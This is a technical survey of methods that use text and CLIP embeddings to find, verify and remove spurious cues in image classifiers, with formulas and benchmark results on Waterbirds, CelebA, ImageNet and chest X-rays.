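A language model can write thousands of candidate phrases. Nicolson and colleagues asked a language model what people most often see around each ImageNet class, what parts the class has and which broader category it belongs to. They dropped phrases of more than two words and merged near-synonyms.

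Their method, TextCAVs, ranks the phrases by the directional derivative of the class score along each phrase's vector $v_c$, the same measure of sensitivity that researchers use with concept activation vectors. At the last layer, the score of class $k$ is $w_k\cdot f+b_k$, where $f$ stands for the features of an image, so the derivative is

$$S_{c,k}=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{\big(w_k\cdot(f+\epsilon v_c)+b_k\big)-\big(w_k\cdot f+b_k\big)}{\epsilon}=w_k\cdot v_c$$

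The ranking needs no images because the features cancel. The part that all text embeddings share also has little effect on the ranking, because the mapping is linear and so this part adds about the same number to every phrase's sensitivity for a given class.

High sensitivity doesn't mean a concept is spurious. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the top phrases for "bullfrog" all named frogs, toads or turtles. Someone has to remove these phrases before a setting such as "pond" can reach the top of the list.

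Nicolson and colleagues tested whether the ranking would reveal a bias they had created. They used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports, and removed every patient from the training data who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. Every remaining case of a collapsed lung therefore came with a device. They trained one classifier on the altered data and another on the normal data, then ranked 5,000 random sentences from the reports by sensitivity.

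With the biased classifier, 44 of the top 50 sentences for a collapsed lung referred to support devices, compared with 13 with the normal classifier. The share of sentences related to the condition itself fell from 56% with the normal classifier to 4% with the biased one. Testing on data with the same bias could have missed the problem, because the biased classifier's AUROC for a collapsed lung was 0.81 on that data, compared with 0.68 on the normal test data.

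The bias clearly changed the ranking, but the conditions were favourable. The correlation was perfect, the sentences came from reports that mention devices, and the normal classifier provided a baseline. A researcher who had only one classifier and saw 13 device sentences among the top 50 couldn't easily tell a mild bias from noise.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that used an ImageNet network with implanted faults. Each fault made the network tend towards a particular wrong answer when a certain object was in the picture, such as "lawn mower" when there was a spoon. The organisers kept four of these trigger objects secret from the entrants. Nicolson's entry, based on TextCAVs, identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

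TextCAVs can pick out triggers automatically by ranking phrases on the difference in sensitivity between the faulty network and a normal one. The subtraction largely removes the names of the class and similar-looking classes. However, it requires a network that hasn't learned the association, which is a problem for huskies because every network trained on ImageNet was trained on the same images of sled dogs in snow.

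*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the 20,000 most common English words, plus medical terms, so no one has to choose a short list. It studies models that answer questions about images and, like LG-CAV, trains concept vectors to reproduce CLIP's scores. Testing 20,000 words instead of 500 took only eight more seconds.

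They also compared sensitivity with a simpler method, which correlates CLIP's score for a word with the model's output across a set of images. They trained 60 models on artificial pictures in which one feature, such as a green rectangle, usually marked the negative class, then examined them using pictures in which it usually marked the positive class. Sensitivity gave the correct direction of the feature's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for correlation. Correlation did slightly better when both sets of pictures had similar statistics, so it is a reasonable choice when the test images resemble the training data. Sensitivity also failed for concepts of position, such as left and right.

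Even a list of 20,000 words may not include the right description, but a model that looks at the images can propose more specific ones. In *S²COPE* (2026), a trained generator produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" for a collection of skin images in which coloured calibration patches accompany harmless spots. The generator had received no information about the patches. Filtering by such concepts found the affected images with 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall, though the researchers used labels for the patches to choose the concepts.

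### Keywords from captions of misclassified images

Bias-to-Text, the method of Kim, Mo and colleagues, starts from a classifier's mistakes. A captioning model describes the misclassified images of a class, and a program extracts keywords from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword $a$ by comparing its text embedding $v_a$ with the images the classifier got wrong and those it got right:

$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{wrong}}}\cos(v_a,x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{correct}}}\cos(v_a,x)$$

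For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85, though the similarities were evidently multiplied by 100. "Bird" scored close to zero because it fits both groups of images equally well.

Kim, Mo and colleagues support the score with its correlation of −0.95 with the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measure accuracy with an AUROC based on the same kind of CLIP similarities. The two measures would be correlated even if CLIP misunderstood the keyword.

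On ImageNet, the method produced some plausible explanations of CLIP's own errors. Photographs of ants that CLIP mistook for bees had the keyword "flower", and photographs of horizontal bars that it mistook for swings had "playground". Other keywords revealed wrong labels. For example, the keyword "bee" in the class "fly" came from photographs of bees mislabelled as flies.

A keyword describes the images that the classifier gets wrong, so it often names the opposite of the cue the classifier relies on. For blond hair in CelebA, the keyword is "man" because the classifier associates blond hair with women. For huskies, the method might return "grass" and "sofa", and a person would have to infer that the missing cue is snow.

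The concepts found also depend on the captioning model. All five models that Kim, Mo and colleagues tried led to "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one led to "lake". The researchers suggest combining several captioning models, and warn that captions may be uninformative for medical and satellite images.

A more basic limit is that the method can find keywords only from the classifier's mistakes on the validation data. If every husky in that data stands in snow, the classifier has no husky on grass to misclassify, so "grass" never becomes a keyword.

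Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, use captions without needing labels or mistakes. They rank a set of images by CLIP's score for a query, then compare how often the captions mention each thing $e$ among the top-ranked images and in the whole set:

$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

Captions are unreliable, but the difference computed from them can still have the right sign. Suppose the captions mention snow for a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. The expected difference is then $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the true one, so its sign is right whenever $\alpha>\beta$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same among the top-ranked images as elsewhere, which could be false if a captioning model mentions the background less often when a large, clear dog fills the frame.

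When Parent and colleagues ranked faces by "person", they found 15 over- or under-represented descriptions that also occurred in a second collection of faces. For 14 of them, the difference in frequency had the same direction in both collections. Their test on Waterbirds is less convincing because it showed that words such as "water" and "trees" were frequent in the captions, but not that the backgrounds were linked to the kinds of bird. Parent and colleagues also note that a difference in frequency doesn't show whether an association is harmful.

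The same comparison would help check a ranking by "in snow". A researcher could caption the 50 lowest-scoring huskies and compare their captions with those of the whole class. If "close-up" or "puppy" appears much more often in the captions of the low-scoring images, those images differ from the rest of the class in more than snow.

### Reading a classifier's weights

A classifier's weights can contain evidence of an association even if no image in the data contradicts it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEE, a method for finding such evidence. BEE trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, using the text embeddings of the class names as its starting weights. If most photographs of fire trucks also show firefighters, training can reduce the classifier's errors by moving the fire truck weights towards firefighters.

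BEE takes candidate phrases from captions of the dataset's images. A language model and a dictionary of word relations then remove phrases that name or describe a class. BEE scores each remaining phrase $c$, with text embedding $t_c$, for each class $k$:

$$s_{k,c}=w_k\cdot t_c-\min_j\, w_j\cdot t_c$$

The subtraction lowers the scores of phrases that are close to every class. BEE sorts the phrases by score and keeps those that come before the scores level off.

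Although the method follows how weights drift during training, this score uses only the final weights. A phrase that CLIP already places near "fire truck" could therefore score highly without any drift. Subtracting the phrase's score at the starting weights would show how much the training added.

On Waterbirds, BEE returned words such as "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds, and "water", "boat" and "lifeguard" for waterbirds. On CelebA, it found no words for blond hair, but returned words such as "man" and "hat" for other hair colours. When Păduraru and colleagues added these terms to CLIP's prompts, worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 73.1% on CelebA. Keywords from Bias-to-Text gave 48.1% and 72.8%, so BEE's advantage over Bias-to-Text was small on these two datasets, both of which contain counterexamples.

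To test BEE without counterexamples, Păduraru and colleagues removed the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, from the training data. They trained a classifier with a penalty for placing one class closer than another to a listed concept. With BEE's concepts, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.9%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary training and 46.6% for a penalty on random concepts. BEE had therefore identified relevant cues from data in which bird and background always matched. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

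For ImageNet, which has no labels for spurious cues, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of several descriptions and checked the pictures by hand. The descriptions came in pairs, one of an animal alone and one of the same animal with something that BEE had linked to a different class.

| Animal and added concept | Correct without the concept | Correct with it | Wrong answer linked to the concept |
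|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl with firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | "Fire truck", 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog with a man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | "Crossword", 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog near shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | "American lobster", 37.2% |

The result for firemen is strong evidence of an association, because a smaller or partly hidden bird wouldn't by itself make a classifier predict "fire truck". With the Bernese mountain dog, accuracy fell by 89 points but predictions of "American lobster" rose by only 37 points, so most of the added errors were predictions of other classes.

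The size of the effect depends on the pictures and the classifier. With 20 pictures of peafowl and firefighters from another image generator, accuracy was 50%. Other ImageNet models, trained without CLIP, also did worse when firefighters were present. This supports the view of Păduraru and colleagues that the association comes mainly from the dataset. The accuracy of these other models on these pictures ranged from 4.6% for AlexNet, an early network, to 81.5% for a more recent transformer.

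Unlike these tests, which add a cue to the wrong class, a search for counterexamples looks for images of the right class that lack the cue. A classifier that labels images with firefighters as fire trucks may still recognise a fire truck without them. To check, a researcher could rank images in the fire truck class by "with firefighters" and test the classifier on the lowest-ranked ones.

### Finding concepts before naming them

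Captions and word lists can't suggest a pattern that nobody has put into words. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, find directions in CLIP's image embeddings first and name them afterwards. They put the embeddings of many images into the rows of a matrix $A$ and approximate it as

$$A\approx ZY^{\top}$$

Each column of $Y$ is a concept direction, and each row of $Z$ shows how strongly one image expresses each concept. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix, finds a small set of directions that keeps as much of $A$ as possible. Rotating these directions together gives an equally good approximation, so the original ones have no special meaning. Zhao and colleagues choose the rotation that makes most entries of $Z$ close to zero and a few large, so that each image expresses only a few concepts.

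The first test checks whether the embeddings have preferred directions by comparing the original data with a copy in which each image's vector is rotated at random. ImageNet photographs showed clear structure but images of random noise did not, which suggests that the test doesn't find concepts everywhere.

The method names a direction by picking the closest descriptions from a pool of texts. One direction grouped photographs of butterflies feeding on flowers, and its closest texts described them accurately. Another grouped photographs of screws, but its closest texts included "Picture with two drumsticks" and "Close-up of bassoon reeds". These names were wrong even though the group of images was coherent, presumably because the pool contained no better description.

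Removing the directions associated with backgrounds raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7%, so the decomposition had isolated much of the background. However, Zhao and colleagues chose which directions to remove by comparing them with texts about birds and backgrounds, which required already knowing that the background was the problem.

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) automate that decision too. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of image patches and have GPT-4o describe the images that activate each concept most. To decide whether a concept is essential to a class, they hide the parts of the image that contain it, then show only those parts, and measure how CLIP's similarity to the class name changes. They flag a nonessential concept as a bias if its average activation in the class is unusually high. One such concept is the beach,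 which appears in about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles.

This procedure could make errors in two ways. It flags a concept by its strength within one class, without comparing it with other classes, so it could count a background common throughout the dataset as a bias in every class. It also uses CLIP to identify which concepts are essential. CLIP recognises baby pacifiers much less often when no baby is in the picture, so the procedure might classify the baby as an essential part of the pacifier and miss the bias.

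Choi and Lim tested the method on datasets with known biases by retrieving the ten test images that it ranked highest for each suspected cue. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all the retrieved images contained the right cue, and the same was true for two earlier methods that analyse a classifier's errors. On NICO++, which has more varied settings, 73% to 74% of the images contained the right cue, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

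They also divided ImageNet's validation images by how strongly each image showed the essential concepts, such as parts of the object, and the biases. Accuracy across 34 models was highest when both were strong, lower when only the biases were weak, lower still when only the essential concepts were weak, and lowest when both were weak.

The method can find only concepts that CLIP represents, and it was less accurate for textures and facial emotions than for objects. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) takes a related approach but looks for concepts inside the classifier under study. It linked "graffiti" to freight cars and "bird feeder" to hummingbirds, as earlier work had.

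### Checking a name against images

All of these methods produce a word or phrase that may not describe what the vector responds to. Janizek and colleagues found that "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) raised a model's estimated probability that a skin spot was malignant. But the images that activated the two concepts most showed blue and purple ink, which doctors use to mark a spot before a biopsy, rather than tattoos or bleeding. A researcher who trusted the names might have concluded that the model relied on a medical symptom.

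Janizek and colleagues drew purple dots on generated pictures of skin, and the model's estimate of malignancy rose in the cases they had predicted. In the same study, "hair" responded to pictures of the scalp. Even with simple artificial shapes, the expected words "empty" and "filled" were not significant, while "loops" and "spots" were.

A researcher can check a candidate concept for a text-based search by ranking the images in the class by their similarity to the phrase, then looking at the top and bottom images. If the top images for "tattoo" show ink marks, "purple ink marks on skin" is a better phrase. The new phrase needs the same check, because CLIP may not represent it as well as the common word it replaces.

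## Using the images found: better concept vectors and less biased classifiers

Checking a phrase by looking at both ends of its ranking also provides example images of the concept, which the text vector was meant to make unnecessary. These images can produce a second, possibly more accurate concept vector, or serve as training data for a classifier that relies too much on a cue. Another approach needs no example images and uses the text vector itself to remove the cue from CLIP's embeddings.

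### Refining a vector with its own ranking

Moayeri and colleagues propose a way to refine concept vectors when they discuss the limits of their method. For "in snow", it goes as follows:

1. Choose classes with a high average score for the phrase, such as sled dogs.
2. Within each class, take the highest-scoring images as positives and the same number of lowest-scoring images as negatives.
3. Look at the images and remove the errors.
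4. Average the embeddings, or train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, as for an ordinary concept activation vector.

They did not test this procedure. There is some reason to expect it to work, because directions learned from labelled images ranked images by faces, crowds and picture quality better than text vectors did. An image-based vector also avoids the mismatch between text and image directions, and a researcher can build it in any model's feature space without an aligner.

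It is better to subtract the average of the negatives from the average of the positives, because the positives' average alone would keep what all images have in common. This difference is also safer than a linear classifier when there are few images. With 50 positives and 50 negatives in CLIP's 512 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the images were assigned to them at random.

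### Why the positives and negatives should share classes

If the images came from all of ImageNet, the positives would mostly show sled dogs and snowploughs, and the negatives might show teapots and keyboards. The resulting vector would point partly towards snow and partly towards dogs.

This could spoil a ranking of huskies, as an invented example shows. Each image has two numbers, one for snow and one for how prominent the dog is. If the positives average (1, 0.8) and the negatives (0, 0), the difference is (1, 0.8). A close-up of a husky on grass, at (0, 1), scores 0.80, while a distant husky in a snowfield, at (0.5, 0.3), scores 0.74. If both sets contain the same classes and the dogs are equally prominent, the difference is (1, 0), and the close-up scores 0 and the distant husky 0.5.

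Balancing the classes doesn't guarantee that the dogs are equally prominent in images with and without snow. Huskies without snow may appear in close-ups more often, and huskies in snow may wear a harness more often. Using several classes helps with the harness, because snowploughs and skis don't have harnesses, but it doesn't help with anything that accompanies snow in every class, such as an outdoor setting.

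### How errors carry over

Some errors in the first ranking are fairly harmless. If half of the negatives are ordinary snowy pictures, the difference between the averages is half as long and noisier relative to its length, but it still points in the same direction.

Errors that come from the text vector itself are worse, because they affect which images reach the ends of the ranking. Suppose the embeddings within a class are normally distributed, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. If a researcher selects images by their dot product with the text vector $v$ and removes none by eye, the expected difference between the averages points along

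$$\Sigma v$$

In an earlier example, the text vector for snow overlapped with the image direction for snow by 0.6 and with the direction for pine trees by 0.3. Suppose snow and trees vary independently within the class. If snow has four times the variance of trees, the new vector weights them 2.4 to 0.3, or 8 to 1, which is much better than the text vector's 2 to 1. If trees have four times the variance of snow, the new vector weights snow and trees 0.6 to 1.2 and so responds more to trees than to snow.

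A linear classifier that corrects for these differences in variance would undo the multiplication by $\Sigma$ and return the original vector. Under these assumptions, only inspecting the images by eye adds knowledge about snow. Inspection still leaves some bias, because huskies in a forest without snow score too high to reach the bottom. The negatives therefore contain few trees, even after someone removes every snowy picture. Adding snow-free huskies from a random sample of the class would reduce this problem.

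A model can do part of the inspection. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a study of how the human brain represents images, uses a language model to propose negative concepts. For snow, these might include "on grass". CLIP retrieves the 100 images that best match a negative concept and reranks them to put those least similar to the original concept first. A vision-language model then checks that the negative concept is present and the original one is absent. The study uses these images to validate its findings rather than to build a better vector, but the same steps would work within a class.

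### The closest test

Huang and colleagues' LG-CAV, which trains a vector to reproduce CLIP's scores, comes closest to testing the refinement. For each concept, it trains on 1,000 images, half with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase and half with the lowest. These images produced better vectors than randomly chosen ones. Adding more images helped at first but eventually made no difference.

Huang and colleagues tested how well the vectors separated images of each of 468 concepts from images of other concepts. The figures below are for a ResNet-50.

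| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary concept activation vector, 10 positives and 10 negatives | 71.3% |
| Vector from text, as in Moayeri and colleagues | 72.4% |
| LG-CAV without rescaled scores | 67.5% |
| LG-CAV with rescaled scores | 74.2% |
| Full LG-CAV | 76.5% |

LG-CAV also used the 20 labelled images, so its gain of about 5 points over the ordinary vector is the best measure of what the images ranked by CLIP contributed. Without the rescaling, the CLIP-ranked images made the vector worse.

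This supports using the ends of a ranking, but not the whole proposal. LG-CAV doesn't balance the classes, and nobody removes CLIP's errors, so the vector learns them too. The test also pools many kinds of images, so it gives little information about ranking huskies by snow.

### Retraining a classifier on low-ranked images

Wang and colleagues used low-ranked images to make classifiers less biased. They ranked the images using a network's neurons rather than text. They then continued training five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 ImageNet classes with a known spurious cue, 35,700 images in all. The models included ResNets and vision transformers, trained with labels, without labels or adversarially.

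They changed only the classification head, the last layer, which turns features into class scores. Earlier research suggested that networks already compute the features needed to recognise unusual images but weight them badly. Keeping the other layers fixed also means that each image passes through the network only once, so the whole process takes minutes on one graphics processor. They stopped training when the spurious gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked images fell below 5 points.

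The gaps shrank by 10 to 20 points, while accuracy on the whole validation set fell by 1 to 3 points. Some loss is expected because the validation images contain the same correlations as the training images. If most huskies in both sets stand in snow, a classifier that ignores snow loses information that helps identify them.

Wang and colleagues compared the low-ranked images with two other training sets of 100 images per class. The first was random images from the same 357 classes, included because extra training on only some of ImageNet's classes could itself change the results. These did not close the gap. Training on the second set, images that the original model had misclassified, closed the gap a little more than training on random images but far less than training on low-ranked images, and it substantially lowered validation accuracy.

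Their explanation is that a model can misclassify an image for many reasons besides a missing cue, including a wrong label, and training on mislabeled images may teach the model those wrong labels. This is plausible, since wrong labels are very common among the ImageNet images that every classifier gets wrong. Low-ranked images can also be clearer than typical ones. For example, the low-ranked lighters are easier to see than the high-ranked ones, which show a flame in the dark.

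The reduction in the gap overstates the benefit somewhat. The retrained models were about equally accurate on images of every rank, but they were far less accurate on high-ranked images than the models trained on random images. For example, a gap falls by 15 points if accuracy rises by 5 points on unusual images and drops by 10 on typical ones. The same kind of ranking was also used both to select the training images and to measure the result. If blurred pictures collect at the bottom of the ranking, the model may partly have learned to recognise blurred pictures. Human labels for the cue would make the test more independent.

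### Retraining with a text ranking

Wang and colleagues suggest doing the same with images ranked by text, but report no experiment. By the earlier calculation, in a class of 1,300 images where 10% lack snow, a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 would put about 42 snow-free images among the lowest 100, compared with about ten in a random 100. Most training images would still show snow, but the correlation would be much weaker.

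Removing the snowy images by hand takes a few minutes for one class, but would take about 20 hours for 357 classes at two seconds per image. A researcher who tests the classifier on the same class should keep some of the counterexamples out of the training set.

Huang and colleagues did retrain classifiers with text-guided vectors, but they gave more weight to training images that strongly showed a concept related to the class, such as "a cat animal with orange stripes" for tiger cat, rather than to images without a spurious cue. For ImageNet as a whole, they used phrases of the form "a photo of class k, not k'", where k' is the class most often confused with k. CLIP tends to ignore "not", so these vectors may have represented both classes. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 76.5%. They measured overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the models improved on counterexamples.

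### Removing the cue from CLIP's embeddings

When CLIP itself is the classifier, a researcher can leave the model unchanged and alter the embeddings. The simplest way is projection, which removes the part of an image embedding $x$ that lies along the cue's vector $v$, scaled to length one:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot v)\,v$$

In *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) introduced RoboShot, which does this using cues from a language model. For example, they prompt the language model for spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and it may output "water background" and "land background". The difference between the two text embeddings is the vector to remove. They also prompt for true differences, such as beak length, and strengthen those.

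On Waterbirds, RoboShot raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 27.3% to 45.2% but lowered its average accuracy from 88.7% to 79.9%. Removing the spurious cues without strengthening anything raised worst-group accuracy to 35.8%, about half of the full gain. With ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%.

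### Shifting instead of projecting

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, move the embeddings instead of projecting them. Their method, TIE, works as follows on Waterbirds:

1. Embed one prompt for each value of the cue, here "a photo with a water background" and "a photo with a land background", and scale each vector to length one. Call the vector for background $a$ $v_a$.
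2. Divide the images into groups by background.
3. For each group, compute the average dot product of its image embeddings with $v_a$. Call this average $\lambda_a$.
4. Subtract $\lambda_a v_a$ from every image embedding in the group.
5. Classify the shifted embeddings with the usual prompts, "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird".

The method requires no training or class labels, but it needs a collection of images to compute $\lambda_a$. Step 2 requires background labels. A variant called TIE* uses CLIP to infer them by choosing the background prompt with the higher similarity to each image.

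The shift moves every image embedding in a group by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Lu and colleagues justify the shift with a simplified model in which an embedding has one coordinate for the background and one for the bird. The background coordinate averages +1 for water and −1 for land, and the bird coordinate averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. They prove that the sum of the four groups' accuracies is highest when the shift moves each group's average background coordinate to zero.

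For example, suppose both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the classifier adds them, predicting "waterbird" if the sum is positive. The average sum is 2 for waterbirds on water and 0 for waterbirds on land, so the classifier correctly classifies 92% of waterbirds on water and 50% of those on land. After the shift, both averages are 1 and both accuracies are 76%. Overall accuracy can therefore fall if most waterbirds are on water, because the shift lowers accuracy for that group.

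The table below gives worst-group accuracies from Lu and colleagues' experiments. Its "unchanged" figures differ from those reported for RoboShot above, so only figures from the same paper are comparable.

| Dataset and CLIP model | Unchanged | RoboShot | TIE | TIE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 54.4% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 45.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
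| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 26.6% | 53.0% | 34.1% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 80.5% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 82.6% | 84.6% | 82.0% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 75.3% |

With true background labels, TIE more than doubled the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, and average accuracy stayed at about 84%. With inferred labels, average accuracy fell to 79%. On a collection of satellite images with 62 classes, where the spurious cue was the region of the world, worst-group accuracy rose only from 18.1% to 20.2%.

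For the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a method that changes only the text embeddings reached 64.8%, better than either version of TIE. Lu and colleagues suspect that the background's text direction doesn't match its image direction in this model. If so, a vector refined with mined images might work better than one built from text alone.

### When the inferred cue is wrong

When CLIP mislabels an image's background, TIE* shifts the image in the wrong direction. In the simplified model, a waterbird on land starts with an average background coordinate of −1. If CLIP labels the background as water, TIE* subtracts 1, which gives −2. The classifier then recognises only 24% of these birds, compared with 50% if TIE* had not shifted them.

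This is compatible with the finding that CLIP separates the backgrounds in Waterbirds almost perfectly, because that finding was measured by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Two prompts can order the images well and still put the boundary between land and water in the wrong place.

Labelling some backgrounds by hand solves much of the problem. Lu and colleagues trained a small network on 100 to 1,000 images with background labels and used its predictions in place of CLIP's guesses. With 1,000 labels, the worst-group accuracy of ViT-B/32 nearly matched the accuracy with true labels.

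Rewording the prompts is easier but helps less reliably. Averaging each background prompt with four synonyms, such as "ocean" and "lake" for water, raised the worst-group accuracy of TIE* from 61.2% to 65.0% for ViT-B/32 but made no real difference for ViT-L/14. Replacing "water" and "land" with the very general words "fluid" and "ground" lowered worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 from 61.6% to 54.0%.

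### When the cue also carries information about the class

Removing a cue can also remove evidence about the class. In an example from Adila and colleagues, the embedding of a photograph of a landbird over water has components of 0.7 along the water direction and 0.3 along the landbird direction. The vector built from the language model's answer is imperfect, with components of 0.9 for water and 0.1 for landbird. Projecting this vector out of the embedding leaves −0.02 for water and 0.22 for landbird. This corrects the prediction but removes about a quarter of the landbird component.

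The loss can be more serious if the vector for water also contains some "waterbird", as it probably does, because the two occur together in CLIP's training data. In the simplified model above, a perfect vector gives 84% accuracy in every group with projection and 76% with shifting. If the vector is instead (1, 0.5), with half as much waterbird as water, worst-group accuracy falls to 67% with projection and 71% with shifting. This assumes that the land vector is its exact opposite and that both kinds of bird are equally common on each background. In both cases, waterbirds on water are now among the groups with the lowest accuracy, because removing the water also removes evidence of the bird.

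Lu and colleagues checked for this on Waterbirds by comparing waterbirds and landbirds on the same background. The two groups' average dot products with the background vector did not differ significantly. But the backgrounds in Waterbirds are artificial. In ordinary photographs, waterbirds on water are often swimming, so the background is linked to how the bird looks.

In *PRISM*, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) try to protect the class information. They have a language model write scene descriptions that combine each class with each cue, then learn a linear projection from the text embeddings. Training pulls together descriptions of the same bird on different backgrounds, and pushes apart descriptions of different birds on the same background if they are too similar. For CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.4% to 84.2% and overall accuracy from 89.3%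 to 93.6%. A simpler version that only projects out the cues reached 69.5% worst-group accuracy and 92.6% overall.

The method needs no images for training, but the result depends heavily on which language model writes the descriptions. Unchanged CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 72.8% on CelebA. The method raised this to 84.0% with descriptions from GPT-4o but lowered it to 58.9% with those from a Llama model. Without labelled images, a user couldn't tell whether the projection had helped or done harm.

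Waterbirds has only two classes, and the background defines neither. In ImageNet, however, most of the spurious features that Wang and colleagues found were core features of another class. Removing water from every embedding might help CLIP recognise otters on land, but it would also remove much of what identifies a lakeshore. Retraining the classification head can avoid this because each class has its own weights, so the head can rely less on water for otters while still using it for lakeshores.

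Projection can be equally selective if it changes the class vectors instead of the images. For a class vector $w$,

$$\big(x-(x\cdot v)v\big)\cdot w=x\cdot\big(w-(w\cdot v)v\big)$$

so removing water from an image has the same effect on a class's score as removing it from that class's vector. A researcher could therefore remove water from the vector for "otter" and leave "lakeshore" alone. The otter scores would then need a constant correction, since the removal changes their average relative to the other classes.
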